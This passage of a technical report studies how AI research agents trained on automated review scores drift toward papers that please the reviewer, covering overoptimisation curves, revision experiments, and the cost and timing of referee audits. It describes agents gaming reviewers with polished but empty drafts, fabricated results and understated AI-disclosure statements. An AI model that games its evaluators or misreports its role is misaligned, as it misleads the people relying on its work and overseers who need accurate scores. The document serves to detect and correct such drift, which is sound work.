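If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, error accounts for the same share of the gain in review score however many drafts the agent writes. The gap grows, but so does quality, so choosing from more drafts always helps. This changes if a few papers have a much larger gap than the rest.

In an invented example, 99 percent of an agent's drafts are ordinary. Their automated scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between two drafts' referee scores would be, on average, half the difference between their automated scores. The other 1 percent are polished drafts with little content. The automated reviewer gives these 7 on average, with the same standard deviation, and referees give them 4. The developer keeps every draft whose automated score is above a threshold.

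| Threshold | Drafts written per paper kept | Polished share of kept papers | Average automated score | Average referee score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 5% | 6.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 36 | 18% | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 342 | 54% | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 3,863 | 88% | 9.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

The automated score rises all the way down the table, while the referees' score rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. An audit of unselected drafts would have found almost no gap, because only one draft in 100 is polished. Training on the score can have the same effect without thousands of drafts, since the agent learns to write polished drafts directly.

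### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall on chatbot answers. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model (a model that scores answers as people would) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against one of the small models and recorded the large model's scores for the results.

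They fitted one curve for picking the best of $n$ answers and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the improvement in the large model's score since the start. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the benefit declines. Both constants depend on the method.

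For best-of-$n$, $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so the distance grows very slowly with the number of drafts. It is about 0.7 for the best of 3, 1.9 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

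Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to answers unlike any that the small reward model learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one did, but the study compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Current agents are much more capable, so these results don't predict how they will behave.

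In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the curves to methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and found the same problem. SimPO, which CycleResearcher uses, is one of these methods.

A judge can also get worse without any optimisation against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The training answers came from older models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems. On answers from newer models, which solved 42 to 50 percent, the judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, even though nobody had trained the newer models to score well with these judges. An agent may therefore cause some paper drift just by improving.

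None of these studies used research papers. The curves probably have the same general shape for papers, but the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a research agent are unknown, and so is the point at which its papers start to get worse.

### What revision does to scores

*Review Arcade* tested how far repeated revision can raise a paper's automated score. It used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for natural language processing conferences, where referees score papers from 1 to 5. About a third of the submissions had been rejected. The same open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited each paper for ten rounds, basing each round's edits on the latest review. As a control, the model also rescored the unedited papers.

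| Edits allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Rewording, with no explicit ban on deeper changes | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any change, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36 percent of papers after cosmetic edits, but they also rose for 27 percent of the untouched control papers. A developer who keeps a revision whenever its score goes up would count those untouched papers as improved. Cosmetic editing had a real but small effect, and it worked better on rejected papers, where 42 percent of scores rose and 19 percent fell.

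Allowing the editor to invent results didn't help more than cosmetic editing did. This is weak evidence that reviewers can detect fabrication, because the editor rarely invented results. It mostly added methodological detail, which may have contradicted other parts of the paper.

No referee read the edited papers, so some of the higher scores may reflect clearer writing. The editor also didn't learn from one paper to the next. An agent in training would, and could become much better at raising its scores.

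AppliedScientist's improvements are more likely to be real, because its agent also edits code and runs new experiments. In a control run by Vats and colleagues, the agent had the same tools but got a fixed instruction to review its own work, and its papers improved much less. The automated reviewer's feedback evidently made a difference, but the control can't show whether it led to better research or only to papers that suited the reviewer.

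The guiding reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 on the original papers to 6.53 on the best revisions, while the Stanford reviewer's rose from 5.50 to 6.15. The guiding reviewer therefore went from slightly stricter than the Stanford reviewer to clearly more lenient, a shift of 0.51 points, or 44 percent of the rise in its own average. Some of that shift may come from the research agent exploiting the guiding reviewer. Some may come from a difference in scale, since the Stanford score comes from a regression, which pulls scores towards the average.

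Referees could settle most of this by reading the 30 originals and the 30 final revisions in random order, without knowing which was which. If their scores vary as much as they did at NeurIPS in 2014, three referees per version would be enough to detect an average improvement of about half a point.

### The AI Scientist's rising scores

Automated review scores for The AI Scientist's papers rose with the release date of the underlying language model (p < 0.00001). By these scores, papers from recent models come close to the standard of a machine learning workshop. Yamada and colleagues conclude that future versions of the system will be considerably more capable.

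There are good reasons to take the trend seriously. The comparison used the same automated reviewer throughout, so reviewer drift isn't an obvious explanation, and nobody trained the agent on the reviewer's scores. Language models have also become much better at writing code and checking their own work, which probably helped the papers at least a little.

However, newer models also write more fluent and confident prose, which can raise automated scores by itself. The p-value shows that the scores rose, but not how much of the rise came from better research rather than better presentation.

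The human evidence is too limited to help, since it comes from only three papers sent to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Yamada and colleagues produced these by hand-picking the most promising outputs at each stage. The workshop's referees knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated but not which ones, and their scores put the one successful paper in the top 45 percent. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

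One acceptance in three papers is statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent, and that range applies only to hand-picked papers. The result shows that the system could produce a paper that referees would accept. It can't confirm the trend, because that would require referee scores for papers from both older and newer models.

### Data that would separate improvement from drift

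The most useful data would come from having the same referees score random samples of papers from an old and a new version of the agent, in the same weeks and without knowing which version wrote each paper. Scoring both samples together prevents changes in the referees' standard over time from affecting the comparison. If the automated score and the referees' score have both risen by a point, the papers are better. If the automated score has risen but the referees' score hasn't changed, the whole rise is paper drift.

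If the gaps have a spread of 1.5 points, telling these two cases apart takes about 28 papers from each version. Giving both versions the same research topics makes the comparison more precise. If the gaps on two papers about the same topic correlate at 0.5, 14 pairs are enough. A developer who has kept the old papers can run this test at any time.

A second experiment would isolate the effect of style. The new model rewords the old version's papers without changing their content. Human referees and the automated reviewer then score the originals and the rewrites. If only the automated scores rise, the automated reviewer is rewarding the new model's prose.

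Referees could also score random papers at different strengths of selection, such as single drafts, the best of 10 and the best of 100. This would give a rough overoptimisation curve for the agent. For example, if the referees' average is 0.6 points higher for the best of 10 than for single drafts, but only 0.5 points higher for the best of 100, the best-of-$n$ formula puts the peak at about the best of 15, and selecting from more drafts than that would make the chosen papers worse. A few dozen referee reports would give a shaky estimate, but they would at least be enough to detect a large decline.

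### The repair cycle

Once audits show that the gap has grown, the developer can try to repair the reviewer:

1. Pause training, and draw a random sample of papers from the current version of the agent.
2. Have referees score the papers, and set some of them aside for testing.
3. Examine the gaps. If they are about the same for every paper, subtract the average. If they depend on the automated score, refit the map from automated scores to referees' scores. If the reviewer puts papers in the wrong order, retrain it or revise its prompt.
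4. Check the repaired reviewer on the papers set aside, and re-score the fixed set to get a new baseline.
5. Resume training, and continue the random audits.

Refitting a monotone map to the automated reviewer's scores doesn't change how it ranks papers, so refitting can't stop an agent that trains on ranked pairs from learning the same bad habits. Preventing this requires retraining the reviewer or changing its prompt.

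Retraining needs more data than a few audits provide. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer could form 2,016 pairs from 64 audited papers, but these would contain far less information than 2,000 separate judgments because they all come from the same 64 scores. A current language model that already reviews well should need fewer examples, but a few dozen audits are probably still enough for little more than adjusting the map or the prompt.

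Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this cycle on chatbot answers, again using a large reward model in place of people. In each round, the large model labelled pairs of new answers to 1,000 prompts, a smaller reward model learned from the labels, and the chatbot trained on the smaller model's scores.

After one round, heavy optimisation made the chatbot worse than it had been at the start, but repeated retraining usually prevented this. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels. Most of the benefit of retraining came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

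Diminishing returns are what Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning predicts. If the developer divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, and nothing else about the curve changes, the final score improves by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

compared with a single round. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Fresh reward models reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers, but they don't remove the ordinary noise that selection also rewards.

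Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they returned the chatbot to its original state before each round of training. When they continued from the latest version, the chatbot failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. A full reset would also erase a research agent's real skills. A compromise is to go back to the last version whose audits showed a small gap.

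### Old audits and late audits

Old audits remain useful for retraining, because a referee's score is still a correct label for the paper the referee reviewed. They don't reliably show the current average gap, but the newest audits alone may be too few to estimate it precisely.

A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose the gap grows by $g$ points a week, referees audit $m$ papers a week, and the developer averages the audits from the last $w$ weeks. The average audit is then $w/2$ weeks old, and the expected squared error is

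$$\left(\frac{g\,w}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{m\,w}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the spread of gaps on single papers. The first term is the error from stale audits and the second is noise. The total is smallest when

$$w = \left(\frac{2\,\sigma_g^2}{m\,g^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

The table assumes five audits a week and a spread of 1.5 points.

| Growth in the gap per week | Best window | Audits in the window | Typical error |
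|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 13 weeks | 66 | 0.23 points |
| 0.1 points | 4.5 weeks | 22 | 0.39 points |
| 0.3 points | 2.2 weeks | 11 | 0.56 points |

The developer doesn't know $g$ but can estimate it from earlier audits. A rough estimate is enough, because the error changes slowly near the best window.

The delay between drawing a paper and using its score can matter more than the window. If referees take six weeks and the gap grows by 0.1 points a week, the estimate lags the current gap by another 0.6 points, more than the typical error in that row of the table. Fitting a line to recent gaps and extending it to the present reduces this error but adds noise. Pausing the agent avoids the problem, because referees are then reading its current papers. If a pause is impractical, the developer can limit how much the agent trains before the next results arrive.

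Once the reviewer is repaired, the agent starts adapting to the new version. In every round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the small and large reward models diverged again as the chatbot moved further from the answers in the training data. The gap measured just after a repair is therefore likely to be the smallest of that round, so it makes sense to schedule the next audit by how much the agent has trained rather than by the calendar. If the gap returns just as quickly after each repair, the repairs are probably fixing individual exploits without making the reviewer harder to exploit.

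### When the agent outgrows its judges

An agent may also become better than its automated reviewer. The reviewer could then underrate good work by mistaking unfamiliar but correct arguments for errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove an extreme version of this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and the models it marks are right whenever the judge is right. Any extra question a better model gets right is then one the judge got wrong, so the judge marks the correct answer as an error and ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

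Human labels can correct the judge's average error, but Dorner and colleagues show that a weak judge doesn't reduce the number of labels by much. Let $s$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the judge's verdict. Write $b$ for the share of answers that are right, and $\mathrm{AG}$ for the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \le \mathrm{AG} \le b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho(s,\tilde{s})^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

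where $\rho$ is the correlation between the truth and the verdict. The best weighted correction needs at least $1-\rho^2$ times as many labels as an estimate without the judge, as in random audits. So if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, it can at best halve the number of human labels, however many answers it marks.

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 papers contain a fatal error, and the judge is wrong about 10 papers. In the best case, the judge catches every fatal error and all its mistakes are false alarms. It flags 20 papers, half of them correctly, which gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.44 and reduces the labels needed by 44 percent. In the worst case, it misses every fatal error and approves all 100 papers, which saves no labels. The judge agrees with the truth 90 percent of the time in both cases, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a judge is useful.

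The theorem assumes that people label a random sample and that the true verdict is yes or no. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, a similar limit applies to the weighted correction. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the bound rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving in labels was usually well below half, and it exceeded half only when a strong judge marked a much weaker model.

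Automated reviewers of papers haven't reached this limit. To halve the number of labels needed, an automated reviewer would need a correlation of 0.71 with a single referee. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't achieve that, because referees disagree too much with each other. The limit matters more for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a result replicates.

Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than doing the task. Some parts of a paper are much easier to judge than to produce. Rerunning code is easier than inventing the experiment, and a computer can check a formal proof that no referee could have found. Recognising an important idea, however, may not be much easier than having one.

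### What referees can certify about papers beyond their skill

The same theorem applies to people, as Dorner and colleagues note for crowdworkers. Suppose an agent's main claims are true more often than referees' verdicts on them are correct. If independent replications provide the true labels, even unlimited referee verdicts can at best halve the number of replications needed. At that point, referees are no longer a good standard for correctness.

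An agent rewarded for referees' scores could learn to write papers that convince both referees and the automated reviewer, and the gap between their scores would stay small even if the results were wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Referees can still certify narrower claims. They can confirm that the code ran, that the numbers in the paper match the logs, and that a formally proved statement is the one the paper claims to prove. They can also judge whether the question matters to their field and whether another researcher could use the result. A referee can make these checks without being able to produce the work, but the checks don't rule out a subtle error in an argument the referee can't follow.

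Developers can measure this weakness by planting errors in some of the agent's papers before referees read them. If referees find fatal errors in 3 of 60 unaltered papers, or 5 percent, but catch only half of the planted errors, the best estimate is that 10 percent of the agent's papers have a fatal error. The true figure may be higher, since real errors are probably harder to find than planted ones. Repeating the test on each new version of the agent, with planted errors of similar difficulty, would show whether referees are losing the ability to check its work.

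## What each check costs and how soon it detects drift

A developer with a limited budget has to decide how many referee reports to buy and for which papers. The decision depends on what a report costs, how long it takes to arrive, and how fast the gap between automated reviews and human judgment is growing.

### Prices and waiting times

Nobody has measured referees' time directly, so every figure is an assumption or comes from a survey. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), a simulation of conference reviewing, assumes two hours for a full review. Journal referees reported taking longer in *Scientific sinkhole* (LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues, 2023), which found a median of four hours for a first review, worth $179 of the referee's salary. That survey is old, since it asked about reviews from 2020, and 44 percent of its respondents worked in Canada.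 *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) cites even older surveys with figures from 5 to 8.5 hours, and values an American referee's time at $69 an hour in 2020.

A few journals pay referees, which puts an actual price on a review. *Biology Open* pays £220 per manuscript to referees it has signed up in advance, but only if they deliver a good report on time. *Biology Open 2025* (Gorelick, 2026) reports that the median time to a first decision fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 days in 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives averages of 5.5 working days for the paid route and 37.7 for conventional review. The difference is very large, but the comparison probably overstates the paid route's advantage, because Gorelick edits the journal and papers for which it had no contracted expert went through conventional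 review.

Payment alone speeds up reviews much less. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues) describes a 2023–24 trial in which a journal offered $250 per review in alternate two-week blocks. The median report took 11 days with the offer and 12 without, and editors rated the two groups' quality the same. The contract and deadline therefore probably contribute more to *Biology Open*'s speed than the fee does. A contract also makes it more likely that every paper drawn for an audit gets a score. At *Biology Open*, 98 percent of referees who accepted a paid invitation delivered a report, compared with 87 percent under the conventional system.

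Automated reviews cost so little that their price hardly matters. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the AAAI-26 system reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day for less than $1 per paper, even though it put each paper through several stages with web search and a code interpreter. Those reviews contained no scores, so a developer would need one more step to get them. Simpler reviews cost far less. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) ran 23,652 reviews for about $1,380, an average of 5.8 cents each at October 2026 list prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost 29 cents per review and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 1 cent. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), GPT-4o reviewed 290 papers in two and a half hours for $104, or 36 cents each.

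Suppose a referee report costs $300 and takes four hours. The $300 is a little more than the journals pay, but may still be too low for a specialist who also has to read the agent's code and logs. At that price, one report costs as much as 300 automated reviews at the AAAI price, or about 5,000 at 5.8 cents each.

### Random audits under steady drift

An agent writes 200 papers a month. The developer knows the average gap at the start, and that average then grows by 0.1 points a month because the agent is learning what the automated reviewer scores highly. Gaps on single papers have a spread of 1.5 points. Each month the developer draws $n$ papers at random and sends each to one referee.

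The simplest test compares each month's average gap with the starting value and ignores earlier months. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, the sample-size formula for random audits says that month $t$ is the first in which the test works if

$$0.1\,t \ge (1.645 + 0.842)\,\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 10 audits a month, drift is detectable once the gap reaches 1.18 points, which it does by month 12. With 40 audits a month the threshold is 0.59 points, reached by month 6, and with 160 it is 0.29 points, reached by month 3.

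Ignoring the earlier months wastes most of the reports. A better test fits a straight line, fixed at the known starting gap, to all the audits so far. If $\bar{G}_t$ is the average growth that the audits show in month $t$, the estimated slope and its standard error are

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum t\,\bar{G}_t}{\sum t^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{n \sum t^2}}$$

The true slope is 0.1, so the standard error has to fall to 0.1/2.487, which happens when $n \sum t^2$ reaches about 1,392. With 40 audits a month, $n \sum t^2$ is 40 × 30 = 1,200 after four months and 40 × 55 = 2,200 after five, so the test first has enough data in month 5.

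| Audits a month | Cost a month | Referee hours a month | Each month tested alone | Line fitted to all months | Cost until the line detects drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3,000 | 40 | Month 12 | Month 7 | $21,000 |
| 40 | $12,000 | 160 | Month 6 | Month 5 | $60,000 |
| 160 | $48,000 | 640 | Month 3 | Month 3 | $144,000 |

The fitted line helps most when audits are scarce. It also works fairly well when drift starts late. If the gap stayed level for six months and then began to grow, the same fit would take eight, five and three months from that point to detect the growth.

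These figures assume that the developer tests once, in the month shown. A developer who tests every month for two years at the 5 percent level, treating each month alone, has a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm if nothing changes. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 24 tests, which raises the threshold from 1.645 standard errors to 2.87. The fitted line then detects drift in months 10, 6 and 4, at a cost of $30,000, $72,000 and $192,000. Those months are slightly pessimistic, because an earlier test may have raised the alarm. A developer who doesn't want to fix the number of tests in advance needs an anytime-valid test.

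Slow referees add to the delay. Reports that take 37.7 working days arrive almost two months after the draw, when the gap has grown by another 0.17 points. With 40 audits a month, switching to referees who answer in a week shortens the delay by about a month and a half. Quadrupling the number of audits shortens it by two months and costs an extra $36,000 a month.

Finding enough referees may be harder than paying them. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) estimates from a survey that a researcher in that field writes between 25 and 32 reviews a year. At that rate, 10 audits a month would take up all the reviewing time of four or five people, 40 would take up that of 15 to 19, and 160 that of 60 to 77.

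A retainer is one way to secure referees. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes how *Biology Open* paid some referees £600 a quarter in 2024 to review up to three manuscripts on request. This costs less than paying £220 per manuscript only if the referee gets all three. An agent that writes 200 papers a month can guarantee referees that much work, provided its papers stay within their fields.

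### The fixed set and escalation in the same case

Re-scoring a fixed set of 200 papers every month costs $12 to $200 and takes no referee time. It will never detect the drift in this example, because the reviewer hasn't changed and the set contains none of the agent's new papers. The set can be free to build if the developer uses old conference papers. A set made from the agent's own papers, with one report on each, would cost $60,000, as much as five months of audits at 40 a month.

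The fixed set detects a new reviewer version almost immediately. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) compares reviews of the same 137 conference papers by six OpenAI models, all now out of date. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. A developer who had moved from o3-mini to o3 would have seen the difference in an afternoon by rerunning the fixed set.

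Li's monitor for chatbot answers also cuts the cost of automated scoring. It scores every answer with a cheap model and only a sample with an expensive one, which costs 64 percent as much as using the expensive model for every answer. A version that costs 21 percent as much missed most real drops in quality. These savings make sense for a company with millions of short answers, but at 200 papers a month they would come to less than the price of one referee report.

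Whether escalation detects the drift depends on how the gap grows. Suppose that some of the agent's papers are inflated, meaning that the automated score is 2 points more generous than before. If the share of inflated papers rises by 5 percentage points a month, the average gap grows by 0.1 points a month. The gaps also vary slightly more, but this barely changes the results for audits. The developer escalates papers when the automated reviewers' scores differ by more than a fixed amount. At the start, it escalates 10 percent of papers, or 20 a month, and pays referees $6,000 a month to review them.

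If the panel disagrees about the inflated papers, escalation is the fastest check. By month 2, all 20 inflated papers go to referees, along with about 18 ordinary ones. An increase from 20 to 38 is far more than chance would explain, so the developer has a warning before any referee reports arrive. This works only if the threshold for escalation is fixed. A rule that always escalates the most doubtful 10 percent would still send 20 papers, and the developer would have to watch the size of the disagreements instead.

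If every model on the panel overrates the inflated papers by about the same amount, escalations fall while the gap grows. In month 6, referees see only about 14 papers, which costs $4,200, even though the average gap is 0.6 points larger.

It is hard to predict which of these will happen. Leysen and colleagues had six automated reviewers rate the same 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, and the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Models whose ratings differ this much might well disagree about an agent's tricks. But part of the difference is noise, and models also share errors, so a developer shouldn't rely on the panel to disagree.

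### Which check detects which change

| Change | Re-scoring a fixed set | Random audits | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewer version | **Detected:** the same papers get different scores | **Conditional:** a large shift shows up, but its cause doesn't | **Conditional:** only if the other models on the panel stay the same |
| Papers written to the reviewer's taste | **Missed:** the set contains none of the new papers | **Detected:** referees read the new papers, though slow growth takes months to show | **Conditional:** only if the models' tastes differ |
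| Rare fabricated results | **Missed:** the set contains none of the new papers | **Conditional:** needs many draws, and referees who can recognise a fabrication | **Conditional:** only if some models notice and others don't |
| Shift in referees' standards | **Missed:** the referees' scores are frozen | **Conditional:** the gap moves, but this looks like paper drift | **Missed:** it compares the models only with each other |

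An agent can tailor a paper's wording to the reviewer's preferences without changing the research. ICLR now requires every paper to state how the authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues changed only that statement, and all six reviewers gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done all the work than when it said that the authors had used none. A milder statement, that an AI research agent had run the experiments under supervision, significantly lowered the ratings from three of the six. An agent trained on such scores could learn to understate its role. Referees would notice only if they read the new papers and knew who had written them.

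A small audit budget is worst at detecting fabrication. If 1 percent of papers contain made-up results, it takes 299 audits to be fairly sure of finding one. That means 30 months at 10 audits a month, 8 months at 40 and 2 months at 160. If referees recognise only half of the fabrications, those times rise to 60, 15 and 4 months. Re-running the code on every paper is likely to cost less than buying that many referee reports.

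*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares ICLR review scores with later citations and may provide an example of the last row. For papers based on proofs, the rank correlation between scores and citations fell from 0.55 for the 2019–2023 conferences to 0.38 for 2024–2025. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the fall may be weak evidence about the referees. If the fall is real, the average gap wouldn't reveal it, because mean scores for proof-based papers didn't change relative to other papers' scores.

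Having current referees re-score old papers would reveal a shift in their average score. If three referees scored each paper originally, one scores it now, and they disagree as much as NeurIPS referees did in 2014, about 50 papers are enough to detect a change of half a point. That costs $15,000, so running the check once a year is probably often enough.

### Dividing a fixed number of reports

The developer can use all 40 monthly reports for random audits or keep some for other purposes. The table shows when a fitted line would detect the same drift, assuming one test and a panel that agrees about the inflated papers.

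| Use of 40 reports | Drift detected | What else the reports provide |
|---|---|---|
| 40 random papers, one referee each | Month 5 | Little about any single paper |
| 13 random papers, three referees each | Month 6 | Fairly reliable scores for those 13 |
| 20 random papers, 20 disputed papers | Month 6 | A second opinion on the worst disagreements |
| 10 random papers, 30 disputed papers | Month 7 | More second opinions |

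An even split between random and disputed papers delays detection of drift by only a month. That seems worthwhile for a developer who cares about individual papers, and it gives an earlier warning if the panel members do disagree.

The developer can also test for drift in each field separately. Suppose the agent works in five fields and the gap grows in only one of them, by 0.5 points a month. The average gap across all fields then grows by 0.1 points a month, and 40 audits tested month by month detect it in month 6. If each field gets eight audits and its own test, with the 5 percent divided among the five, the test for the bad field detects the drift in month 4. But if the gap grows equally everywhere, the separate tests need 17 months. The developer should therefore run both kinds of test on the same reports, although this requires a slightly stricter threshold. Li found the same thing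 with chatbot answers. When a mild drop in quality affected only one topic, a test on the pooled answers missed it in every run, while separate tests with the same sampling rate of 20 percent found it in half the runs.

In the simulation of adaptive audits described earlier, favouring items whose human labels were hard to predict saved only about 10 percent of the labels, and other evidence is less favourable. The best-known method, from *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), works in a similar way, with $u_i$ as the estimate of how wrong the automated score for item $i$ is likely to be. Instead of setting a minimum rate, it mixes in a constant one:

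$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,\eta\,u_i + \lambda\,\frac{B}{N}$$

Here $B$ is the number of labels the budget allows, $N$ is the number of items, and $\eta$ keeps the total number of labels within $B$. Zrnic and Candès set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the published code on a survey of voters with different values of $\lambda$. A value of 1, which ignores the uncertainty estimates, gave slightly narrower ranges for the average than 0.5 did. Results were similar for wine review ratings, politeness ratings and synthetic data. Both values did better than a constant rate with fixed predictions, so using new labels to improve the predictions apparently helped more than using them to choose the next item.

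This work proves that, among rules that set the sampling rate from past results without using the current item, the best one settles on the highest constant rate the budget allows. Li cites it as proof that sampling by uncertainty is no better in the long run than a constant rate, but the theorem doesn't cover rules that use the current item. The evidence on those rules is experimental, and none of it involves research papers. They can help if the uncertainty estimates are good, which is unlikely with only 40 reports a month.

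Arbuzov and colleagues propose a more radical way to save referees' time at conferences. An automated check first screens out 20 percent of submissions. For each remaining paper, twenty people then rank a short summary against nine others, spending six minutes per summary. Only the top 30 percent of submissions get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6, and accepts 95.5 percent of the papers that belong in the top 3 to 10 percent, compared with 74 percent now.

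The simulation assumes that a six-minute judgement of a summary is as reliable as a full review, which nobody has tested. Even if the summary judgements are three times as noisy, the figure is still 85.8 percent. A developer could use such rankings to check, with little reviewer time, whether people and the automated reviewer put papers in the same order. The rankings wouldn't show how far apart their scores are, since a place among ten isn't a score. They also wouldn't expose false claims, because a summary only repeats what the paper claims.

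Arbuzov and colleagues would also send a random 5 percent of the papers that the automated check rejects on to the next stage, to measure how many good ones it rejects. At the scale of NeurIPS 2026, that is about 300 papers. For an agent that writes 200 papers a month and has 40 of them rejected, it is 2 a month. The precision of an audit depends on the number of papers audited and hardly at all on the percentage, so developers should set a number of papers to audit instead of a percentage.

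### Matching the audit rate to the agent's rate of change

For steady drift, a rough formula shows how the number of audits relates to the damage done before detection. The sum of $t^2$ over $T$ months is approximately $T^3/3$. Putting that into the condition for the fitted line gives the growth in the gap by the time the test works:

$$D \approx \left(\frac{3\,(1.645+0.842)^2\,\sigma_g^2\,g}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

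where $g$ is the growth per month, $n$ is the number of audits per month and $\sigma_g$ is the spread of the gaps. With 40 audits and growth of 0.1 points a month, $D$ is 0.47 points.

If the gap grows twice as fast, the developer needs twice as many audits a month to detect it at the same size. To detect the growth by the time the gap reaches half a point, the developer needs about 7 audits a month when $g$ is 0.02, 33 when it is 0.1 and 100 when it is 0.3. All three rates work out to about 33 audits for each 0.1 points of drift, which supports scheduling audits by the amount of training. An agent that trains three times as much this month should get roughly three times as many audits.

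The cube root also means that extra audits soon bring little benefit. Halving $D$ takes eight times as many audits. Going from 10 audits a month to 40 reduces $D$ from 0.75 points to 0.47, and adding another 120 a month reduces it only to 0.30. In most cases that money is probably better spent on faster referees, or on repairing the reviewer once the drift is known.

The developer doesn't know $g$ in advance, but the average automated score is a free guide. If the quality of the papers isn't falling, the gap can't grow faster than that average rises. If the average jumps by 0.3 points in a month after several flat months, the developer should run more audits, whether the cause is better papers or inflated scores. The guide fails if quality is falling, because the gap can then grow while the average stays level, so some audits should continue even when the average is flat.

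The sampling rate can also depend on earlier audit results. Li tested a rule for chatbot answers that starts with a low rate and raises it as a betting test accumulates evidence of a drop in quality. Because the rate depends only on past results, the limit on false alarms still holds. On a faint drop, the rule missed the change in 53 percent of runs, at 28 percent of the cost of checking every answer with the expensive model. A constant rate of 20 percent missed it in 50 percent of runs at 33 percent of the cost, and its typical alarm came slightly sooner. On a severe drop, the rule missed the change in 22 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent for the constant rate.

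In Li's test, the expensive checking was done by a stronger model that could answer at once. Human referees take longer, so a developer who wants to go from 10 audits to 40 at the first sign of trouble needs referees already under contract. Otherwise the extra reports may take almost two months to arrive, and a constant 20 or 30 audits a month would be better.
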